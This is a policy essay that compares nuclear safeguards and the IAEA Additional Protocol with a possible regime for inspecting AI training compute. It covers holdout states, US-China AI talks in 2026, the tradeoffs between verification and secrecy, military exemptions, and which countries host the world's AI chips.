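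The navy's main project is a nuclear-powered submarine. Brazil says the submarine will carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot visit a submarine at sea, so Brazil has been negotiating since 2022 with the IAEA and ABACC over special procedures for the fuel. These procedures have to let the IAEA establish that no uranium has gone missing, but without revealing how the submarine works.

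The secrecy problem looks easier to solve than the disarmament problem, because the IAEA can negotiate access with Brazil but cannot reduce the American arsenal. The Protocol already provides for managed access, and the compromise at Resende shows that Brazil and the IAEA can agree on what an inspector needs to see.

### What the five accepted

Governments had raised the question of unequal inspection even before the NPT opened for signature. West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries that would compete with American and British ones, and they worried that inspectors would take up their engineers' time and learn their commercial secrets while their competitors went uninspected. In December 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer, and the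 other three nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary agreements too. The IAEA can inspect only the plants each of the five chooses to list, and it visits few of them because of cost.

Germany, Japan and others raised the matter again when they negotiated the Protocol in the 1990s. The commercial risk was greater this time because the new measures would open research laboratories and component factories as well as reactors. These governments also had to persuade their own parliaments and companies, which would be harder if the five nuclear-weapon states accepted none of the measures. The five agreed to accept some of them, and each chose which ones.

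| State | Protocol in force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2002 | Mainly reports on nuclear trade and joint work with states that have no nuclear weapons |
| France | 2004 | Mainly activities connected with states that have no nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | 2004, replaced in 2020 | Mainly activities connected with states that have no nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2007 | Mainly reports on nuclear trade and joint work with states that have no nuclear weapons |
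| United States | 2009 | All the model's measures, with an exclusion for national security |

The American protocol is the widest of the five. It took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it, and contains nearly the same exclusion Johnson announced in 1967. The United States can decline to apply the protocol where it would give inspectors access to activities, places or information of direct national security significance, and it decides when that is the case. A 2006 law also generally forbids environmental sampling unless the president has first reported to Congress on the particular request.

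These limits matter little to the IAEA, because the United States is already known to have a weapons programme. The information is useful mainly as evidence about other countries, such as those that buy Chinese equipment. Companies in Japan and Germany can also see from the American protocol that their American competitors fill in the same forms.

For the same reason, the protocols do not address the objections of Egypt and Brazil, which are to the weapons themselves. Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement in 2026, Indonesia asked the five nuclear-weapon states to accept "full scope safeguards", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). Such safeguards would put everything the five have under inspection, and none of them has come close to offering that.

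### Principle or bargaining?

The transcript also contains good evidence that the principle does not require refusal. Indonesia insisted that comprehensive safeguards were the universal standard, but it has had the Protocol in force since 1999. Libya, speaking for the Arab Group, called the Protocol a sovereign choice and condemned Israel's secrecy, but it has had a protocol since 2006. Kuwait complained about Israel in terms very close to Egypt's and has had one since 2003. Jordan, which borders Israel, was among the first countries to join.

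The UAE (2025) urges every state to adopt the Protocol. South Africa supports both disarmament and worldwide adoption. By a rough count from the IAEA's list, about two-thirds of the Non-Aligned Movement's members have a protocol in force. Most governments that share Egypt's and Brazil's complaint have therefore decided that it isn't a reason to refuse.

Egypt applies its principle consistently. In a statement quoted in Human Rights Voices' *First Committee on Disarmament*, its delegate told a UN committee that Israel's position was also a significant obstacle to Egypt joining the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and ratifying the nuclear test ban. A government that only wanted to hide nuclear research would have had no need to stay out of all of these. But refusing them all keeps Egypt's options open and gives it something to trade. Hiroshima for Global Peace records that Egypt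 abstained on a UN resolution about a treaty to end production of bomb material, even though such a treaty might one day bind Israel. Egypt can reply that the treaty would not affect Israel's existing stock.

Brazil's case is weaker as a matter of principle. It has signed but not ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which strongly supports disarmament, urges Brazil to ratify that treaty and conclude an Additional Protocol. Brazil has also never said how much disarmament would be enough. Its 2008 defence strategy demanded progress on disarmament, but Brazil did not accept the Protocol after New START took effect in 2011 and lowered the limit on deployed American and Russian strategic warheads to 1,550 each. Brazil may sincerely resent the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty, but secrecy and independence seem to matter at least as much in its decision.

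Reluctant governments have accepted nuclear commitments for different reasons. Reciprocal inspection helped persuade Germany and Japan, which mainly feared that their competitors would escape inspection. Egypt wanted foreign reactors when it ratified the NPT in 1981, although Israel was still outside the treaty, and it signed its nuclear agreement with the United States that year. Libya wanted an end to sanctions and isolation, and Iran applied the Protocol twice in return for economic and diplomatic gains. South Africa's government had already abandoned its nuclear weapons. No country seems to have accepted the Protocol in return for a step towards disarmament.

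Disarmament might still persuade some holdouts, since no government has offered it on those terms. But this record suggests that negotiators should find out what a holdout actually objects to. If it fears competitors, they can offer reciprocity, and if it fears for its secrets, they can offer better procedures. Egypt's demand is harder to satisfy because it depends on Israel, which has little to gain from agreeing.

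### Washington and Beijing

The countries that already had nuclear weapons wrote the nuclear inspection rules and accepted much lighter inspection themselves. An AI inspection system built that way would inspect Brazil and Egypt closely but exempt the companies training the most powerful models, so it would miss most of what it was meant to find. The central problem is therefore getting the United States and China to consent to inspection, and neither government has offered to let the other inspect anything.

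US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these stalled, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remained sceptical about restraint. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes him on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

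Later that month two security experts, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals ahead of a summit in Washington. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments agree on what "meaningful human control" means. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. These proposals cover conduct and communication, and would not require either country to admit the other's inspectors. Neither government has endorsed them.

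Trump and Xi then agreed on a regular dialogue about the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which differ little except in the name used for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

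On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad, and China objected. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The same day Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026).

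Bessent announced the most specific result on 20 November, when he said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends the 2024 agreement beyond nuclear weapons, but outsiders could hardly check it, because an inspector would have to know how a command centre works during a crisis, and the owner could change the software the next day. The size of a training run is much easier to verify.

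The incident channel resembles the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, except that no agency compares the reports with other evidence. It could still be useful after an accident, when both governments want to prevent a misunderstanding. It would not help with activity that one of them wanted to hide.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls and access to American models. That probably makes it easier for both sides to keep talking, but it also removes the concession China would most want in return for inspection. American trade representative Jamieson Greer had already said that controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. If AI holdouts behave like nuclear ones, the absence of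 that concession matters more than any statement about shared responsibility.

Researchers from both countries are working on more ambitious plans. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, examines past cooperation and argues that verification could expand what the two governments can agree on. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit American and Chinese training runs as well as everyone else's. That would remove Brazil's original complaint, although the American and Chinese veto over inspections would bring some of it back.

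### More assurance, more exposure

Secrecy would be a more serious objection for the United States and China than it is for Brazil. An analyst in War on the Rocks in 2026 discusses the test-ban talks of early 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, and the inspections would also have been a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

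The article describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors watch it. The monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how the operator connects them, how busy they are and what data passes between them. From this they could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models.

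Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general problem. A government needs to see enough to trust the other side, but what it sees may help it in a later war. Missile silos are less of a problem because they are easy to recognise and are separate from civilian life. Biological weapons are harder, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster of AI chips resembles both, since satellites can show the building and its power supply but not what the chips are doing.

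The analyst argues that improving one part of the system can damage another. Better software for detecting a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from the same data. The inspected country then demands tighter limits on what leaves the site. Those limits add uncertainty, which politicians in the other country cite when they ask for more access. In five years, analytical tools could also extract more from records kept today.

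The reply is that a well-designed check can give an answer without revealing the evidence behind it. Dong Ting's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, makes this case and calls for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. The sealed computer described in the proposals for low-trust verification would work this way.

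Nuclear engineers have built something similar. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure plutonium from dismantled weapons while it stayed in a closed container. The equipment compared the plutonium with agreed limits and showed inspectors only a green or red light, not the measurements. The three parties demonstrated that the method could work, but the two governments never put it into use.

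How much a compliance report reveals depends on the rule being checked. Suppose an agreement bans all runs above a certain size, and a sealed device reports every week whether a data centre has complied. An honest operator's device gives the same answer 52 times a year, and a rival learns only that the operator complied. If the agreement instead allows large runs but requires operators to declare them, the answers change whenever a large run begins, and the rival learns the company's schedule. The analyst's example is of this second kind, so it reveals more. A flat ban would reveal less but require a much larger sacrifice.

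Privacy-preserving checks only partly solve the problem. Verifiers must confirm that the device covers all the chips, so they still need an inventory and some physical access. Both sides would also have to trust the device, since the inspected side fears that it transmits secrets and the verifiers fear that its owner has tampered with it. The analyst accepts that the approach is promising but says it is conjecture that it would work against a determined government, which seems right as of 2026.

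Even a perfect device would not help if one country expected to win the race outright. Advance warning is most useful to whoever is behind, and a leader who expects a lasting monopoly gains little by giving it. Bessent said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. As long as American officials believe this, they may cite secrecy as their objection when they want to protect the lead.

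### Military computing

The five nuclear-weapon states could exclude military sites from nuclear inspection because inspectors were not checking whether they had weapons. An AI agreement could not copy the American exclusion so easily. Leading American companies already work for the military, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to do the same. If each government decided for itself what counted as national security, it could exempt its largest data centres from inspection by moving one classified project into them.

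Neither military would readily open its computers to inspectors. Chinese State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one, citing the war in Iran.

A compromise would be to let each military use a fixed number of chips without inspection. The loophole would grow with the number of chips. At full speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need more than three years for a training run of 10^26 operations, while 20,000 would need about two months. An exemption small enough to be safe might be too small for the armed forces. They could train models elsewhere under inspection and run the finished models on the exempt chips, but then they would have to trust the inspection system to keep their most sensitive work private.

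Brazil's submarine is a useful precedent. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA are trying to track a known quantity of uranium into a military programme and account for it when it comes out, without inspecting what happens in between. Inspectors could likewise count the chips that enter a military site and check that nobody has added more. They would not know what the chips computed, so this would work only while the count is low.

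### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no large training runs, so inspection would be a small burden for them, as it is for states with hardly any nuclear material, and many might accept it without much argument. But some governments want access to the technology and a say in the rules before they accept any new duties. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and Egypt, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology.

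This exchange has a nuclear model. Since its early years, the IAEA has helped developing countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power, and the NPT pairs inspection with cooperation on civil nuclear energy. An AI agency might offer computing time, trained staff or access to capable models. A country that wants its hospitals to use AI has a practical reason to accept such an offer, whatever it thinks of American and Chinese data centres.

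China is already offering developing countries access to AI, apparently without asking for inspection in return. In July 2026 Xi promised to help them build their AI capabilities and warned of "new historical injustices" if access remained unequal. The Daily Jagran also reports that he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries. An agency that required inspection in return for its help would have to offer something better, as a reactor seller with conditions must when a competitor has none.

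Sharing oversight with other states would cost the leading powers less money but require them to give up more control. The IAEA's Board has 35 members, and its rules distribute many of the seats by region. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would at first give council seats only to the United States and China, which is close to what Brazil dislikes about the NPT.

Egypt and Brazil have both served on the IAEA's Board many times while refusing the Protocol, so offering board seats without conditions would not bring in the holdouts. An AI agency could instead reserve its seats for countries that accept its full inspections, which would give a government like Brazil's a reason to join that the IAEA has never offered. The United States and China would have to meet the same condition.

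## How many states and how much compute inspection must cover

An AI agency that reserved its seats for inspected countries would have to decide which countries it needed most. The IAEA wants every state to accept the Protocol, and it measures progress by counting states. The Protocol covers 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards, or 76 per cent. Monaco and Japan each add one to that count. It also includes the Holy See, Andorra, Liechtenstein and Palau, none of which has a nuclear industry.

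### Nuclear activity outside the Protocol

Eight of the 44 states without a protocol account for most of the group's nuclear activity. The table lists states that have enriched uranium first, then those with power reactors, then the rest.

| State | Protocol | Main nuclear activity |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Signed 2003, not in force | Enrichment to 60 per cent before the 2025 attacks; one power reactor |
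| Brazil | Not signed | Enrichment; two power reactors; a nuclear submarine in development |
| Argentina | Not signed | A small enrichment plant; three power reactors |
| Belarus | Signed 2005, not in force | Two power reactors |
| Egypt | Not signed | Four power reactors under construction; two research reactors |
| Algeria | Signed 2018, not in force | Two research reactors |
| Saudi Arabia | Not signed | A small research reactor; power reactors planned |
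| Syria | Not signed | A small research reactor; an unresolved case from 2007 |

For most of these countries, the IAEA can vouch only for the declared nuclear material, and in Iran it can't currently confirm even that. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and four years later the IAEA judged that the building was very likely a reactor Syria should have declared. Inspectors visited once, in 2008, and Syria then refused follow-up visits for years. The Protocol would have given the agency a routine way to ask for them.

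Most of the other 36 states have no reactor. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not among the 182. The IAEA inspects only selected plants in India, Pakistan and Israel, and it has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009.

### Coverage by weight

A more useful measure than the number of states is the share of the inspected thing that lies inside them:

coverage = amount in states that accept inspection ÷ amount in all states

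The states with comprehensive safeguards have roughly 150 power reactors, and only eight of these are in states without a protocol. The Protocol therefore covers about 95 per cent of the reactors but only 76 per cent of the states.

The answer is different for enrichment. Six states without nuclear weapons had enrichment plants in early 2025, and three of them (Iran, Brazil and Argentina) had no protocol in force. Weighting by capacity would bring coverage close to 100 per cent, because the German and Dutch plants are much larger than the others. But one of the small plants outside the Protocol produced the uranium that worries inspectors most. Weighted coverage is a good guide only where danger grows with size, which is partly true of AI because the largest training runs generally produce the most capable models.

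### Compute by country

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of large AI computing clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They estimate that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the total performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. China's share appears to have reached 40 per cent in early 2022, but they say this may only reflect gaps in the data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats later Chinese figures from the research organisation Epoch AI as lower bounds, because they include only systems that outsiders could verify.

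A newer estimate, published in October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to work out where AI chips went. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

| States accepting inspection | Clusters, March 2025 | Chips since 2022, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 72% |
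| United States and China | 90% | 82% |
| Ten largest hosts | At least 93% | At least 87% |

The two columns use different methods, so the fall from 90 to 82 per cent may not be a real trend.

The last row is a lower bound. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford University analysis that found only 32 countries hosting the computing power needed for advanced AI. If the 30 countries besides the United States and China split the remaining 18 per cent equally, any eight of them would hold 4.8 per cent, bringing the total for ten countries to about 87 per cent. Some hosts are much larger than others, so the true figure is higher. If the largest eight of the 30 held three-quarters of the remainder, ten states would cover more than 95 per cent.

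The eight countries are harder to name and will probably change. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters includes plans for 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi by 2030, 3 gigawatts in South Korea by 2028 and about 1 gigawatt each in France and India. Projects like these often shrink or run late. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent of the world's compute, Europe 5 per cent and everyone else outside the United States 11 per cent. The United States and China together would still have about 84 per cent.

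The same Oxford analysis found that more than 150 countries have no such data centres. Persuading all of them to admit inspectors would take a lot of diplomacy and add almost nothing to coverage.

### Who hosts, who owns and who uses

These shares count chips by the country they are in, but their owners may be based elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of that compute is in their data centres abroad.

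AI developers may use hardware that belongs to other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five leading American-owned developers, including these two, add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Inspectors who could follow these five companies' work wherever it ran would therefore see roughly a third of the world's AI compute.

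The compute that Chinese companies rent abroad complicates the calculation most. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 China rented about a fifth of its compute in other countries, and about a third of the compute suitable for its most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the overall share at about 24 per cent, with three-quarters of it in South-East Asia, as reported in iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). If China hosts 10 per cent of the world's compute, and a fifth of the compute its companies use is abroad, they use about 2.5 per cent of the world's compute in other countries. An agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss this compute.

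Host governments often don't know who data centres' customers are. Malaysia does not require data centres to name them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, though people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The investment firm Natixis estimated that 32 per cent of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia was linked to China, or 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant turned out to be Chinese (The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*). In December 2026 the American official Jacob Helberg told reporters that knowing where a chip is installed "answers only half the question" (The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

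Smuggling makes the location of chips uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 4 per cent of the world total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Official records may still place many of those chips in other countries.

Under the Additional Protocol, the nuclear research that a state must declare includes work it funds or controls abroad. An AI agreement could similarly require each member to declare its companies' large training runs in every country. This would reveal some of the training in countries outside the agreement, although inspectors would still need the host country's permission to visit.

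The other precedent is Taiwan, which isn't a member of the IAEA. The agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites and applies the Protocol's measures there, under relations it classes as non-governmental. An AI agency could copy this arrangement to count chips at TSMC's factories without requiring any government to recognise Taiwan as a state. China has tolerated the arrangement at the IAEA for decades, but it might accept it less readily for a much more important industry.

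### When smaller clusters start to matter

Applied to Stanford HAI's world total, the remaining 18 per cent comes to the equivalent of about 3 million H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 11,600 H100s for 100 days at full speed, so the countries outside an American-Chinese agreement would have enough chips for more than 250 such runs at once. These chips are scattered and busy with other work, but one illicit run would need less than half a per cent of them.

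Better methods also reduce the compute a training run needs. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Parameter count is not the same as training compute, and a few benchmarks are a narrow comparison, but it is clear enough that a given level of performance now takes less compute.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and 430 H100s could train it in 100 days. At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $13 million, which almost any government could afford. The cluster would be too small to trigger the American rule on rented chips. It would also be outside the scope of the verification methods Baker and colleagues describe,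 which they designed for runs that use thousands of chips for months.

Whether this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If governments only want to watch the most advanced models, the leaders will use the same better methods on far more chips, and a few states will continue to host nearly all of the relevant work. If governments want to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, inspection must cover more states every year, and could eventually have to include countries that have no large data centre today.

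### Would projects move to non-members?

The case for starting with a few states is that two countries host about 82 per cent of the world's compute, and their governments could agree on inspection without waiting for a hundred parliaments. Critics reply that inspection in some countries gives developers a reason to work in others, so the share of compute covered would fall after the agreement took effect.

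The civil nuclear industry does not seem to have moved to avoid the Additional Protocol. Utilities build reactors near their customers, and no company is known to have chosen a country because that country lacked the Protocol. A government that wants a bomb also needs to control the plant and the material itself, so it has little use for an enrichment plant in another country.

The secret trade in equipment was more mobile. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from a factory in Malaysia, which had no protocol. But the network also used workshops in Turkey and South Africa, whose protocols were already in force. Khan's suppliers seem to have gone wherever they found skilled firms and weak export checks, and the Protocol had little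 visible effect on their choice.

AI work moves much more easily than either, because the customer needs only a network connection. After the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of their training to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia within months, according to Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, which cites the Financial Times. DeepSeek kept its training in China because it had already stockpiled enough chips.

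These companies moved to obtain chips, not to escape inspectors, so their example shows how fast a developer can move but not what it would give up to avoid inspection. Moving would put a company's model weights at risk, because training abroad means leaving them on hardware that somebody else controls, in a country whose intelligence services may want them.

A leading company's size would also prevent it from quickly moving its whole operation to non-members. OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than half of what all countries besides the United States and China would have had combined on these estimates. New capacity in non-member countries would take years to build, and if the agreement covered TSMC's output, inspectors would know where the new chips went. A single training run would be much easier to move.

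An American-Chinese agreement could therefore start with two members, but it would soon need to include the countries that rent out large amounts of computing to foreigners. On current evidence these include Malaysia and Singapore, and the Gulf states will probably be among them if they finish their projects. Countries without large clusters could accept lighter duties, such as reporting imports of AI chips and refusing to host large runs that inspectors cannot visit. It would matter more that every country joined if the cost of building a dangerous model kept falling.

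The order of recruitment for an AI agreement would be quite different from the IAEA's. Malaysia has only one small research reactor, so few governments have pressed it to bring its Additional Protocol into force, but it would be one of the first countries to recruit for an AI agreement.
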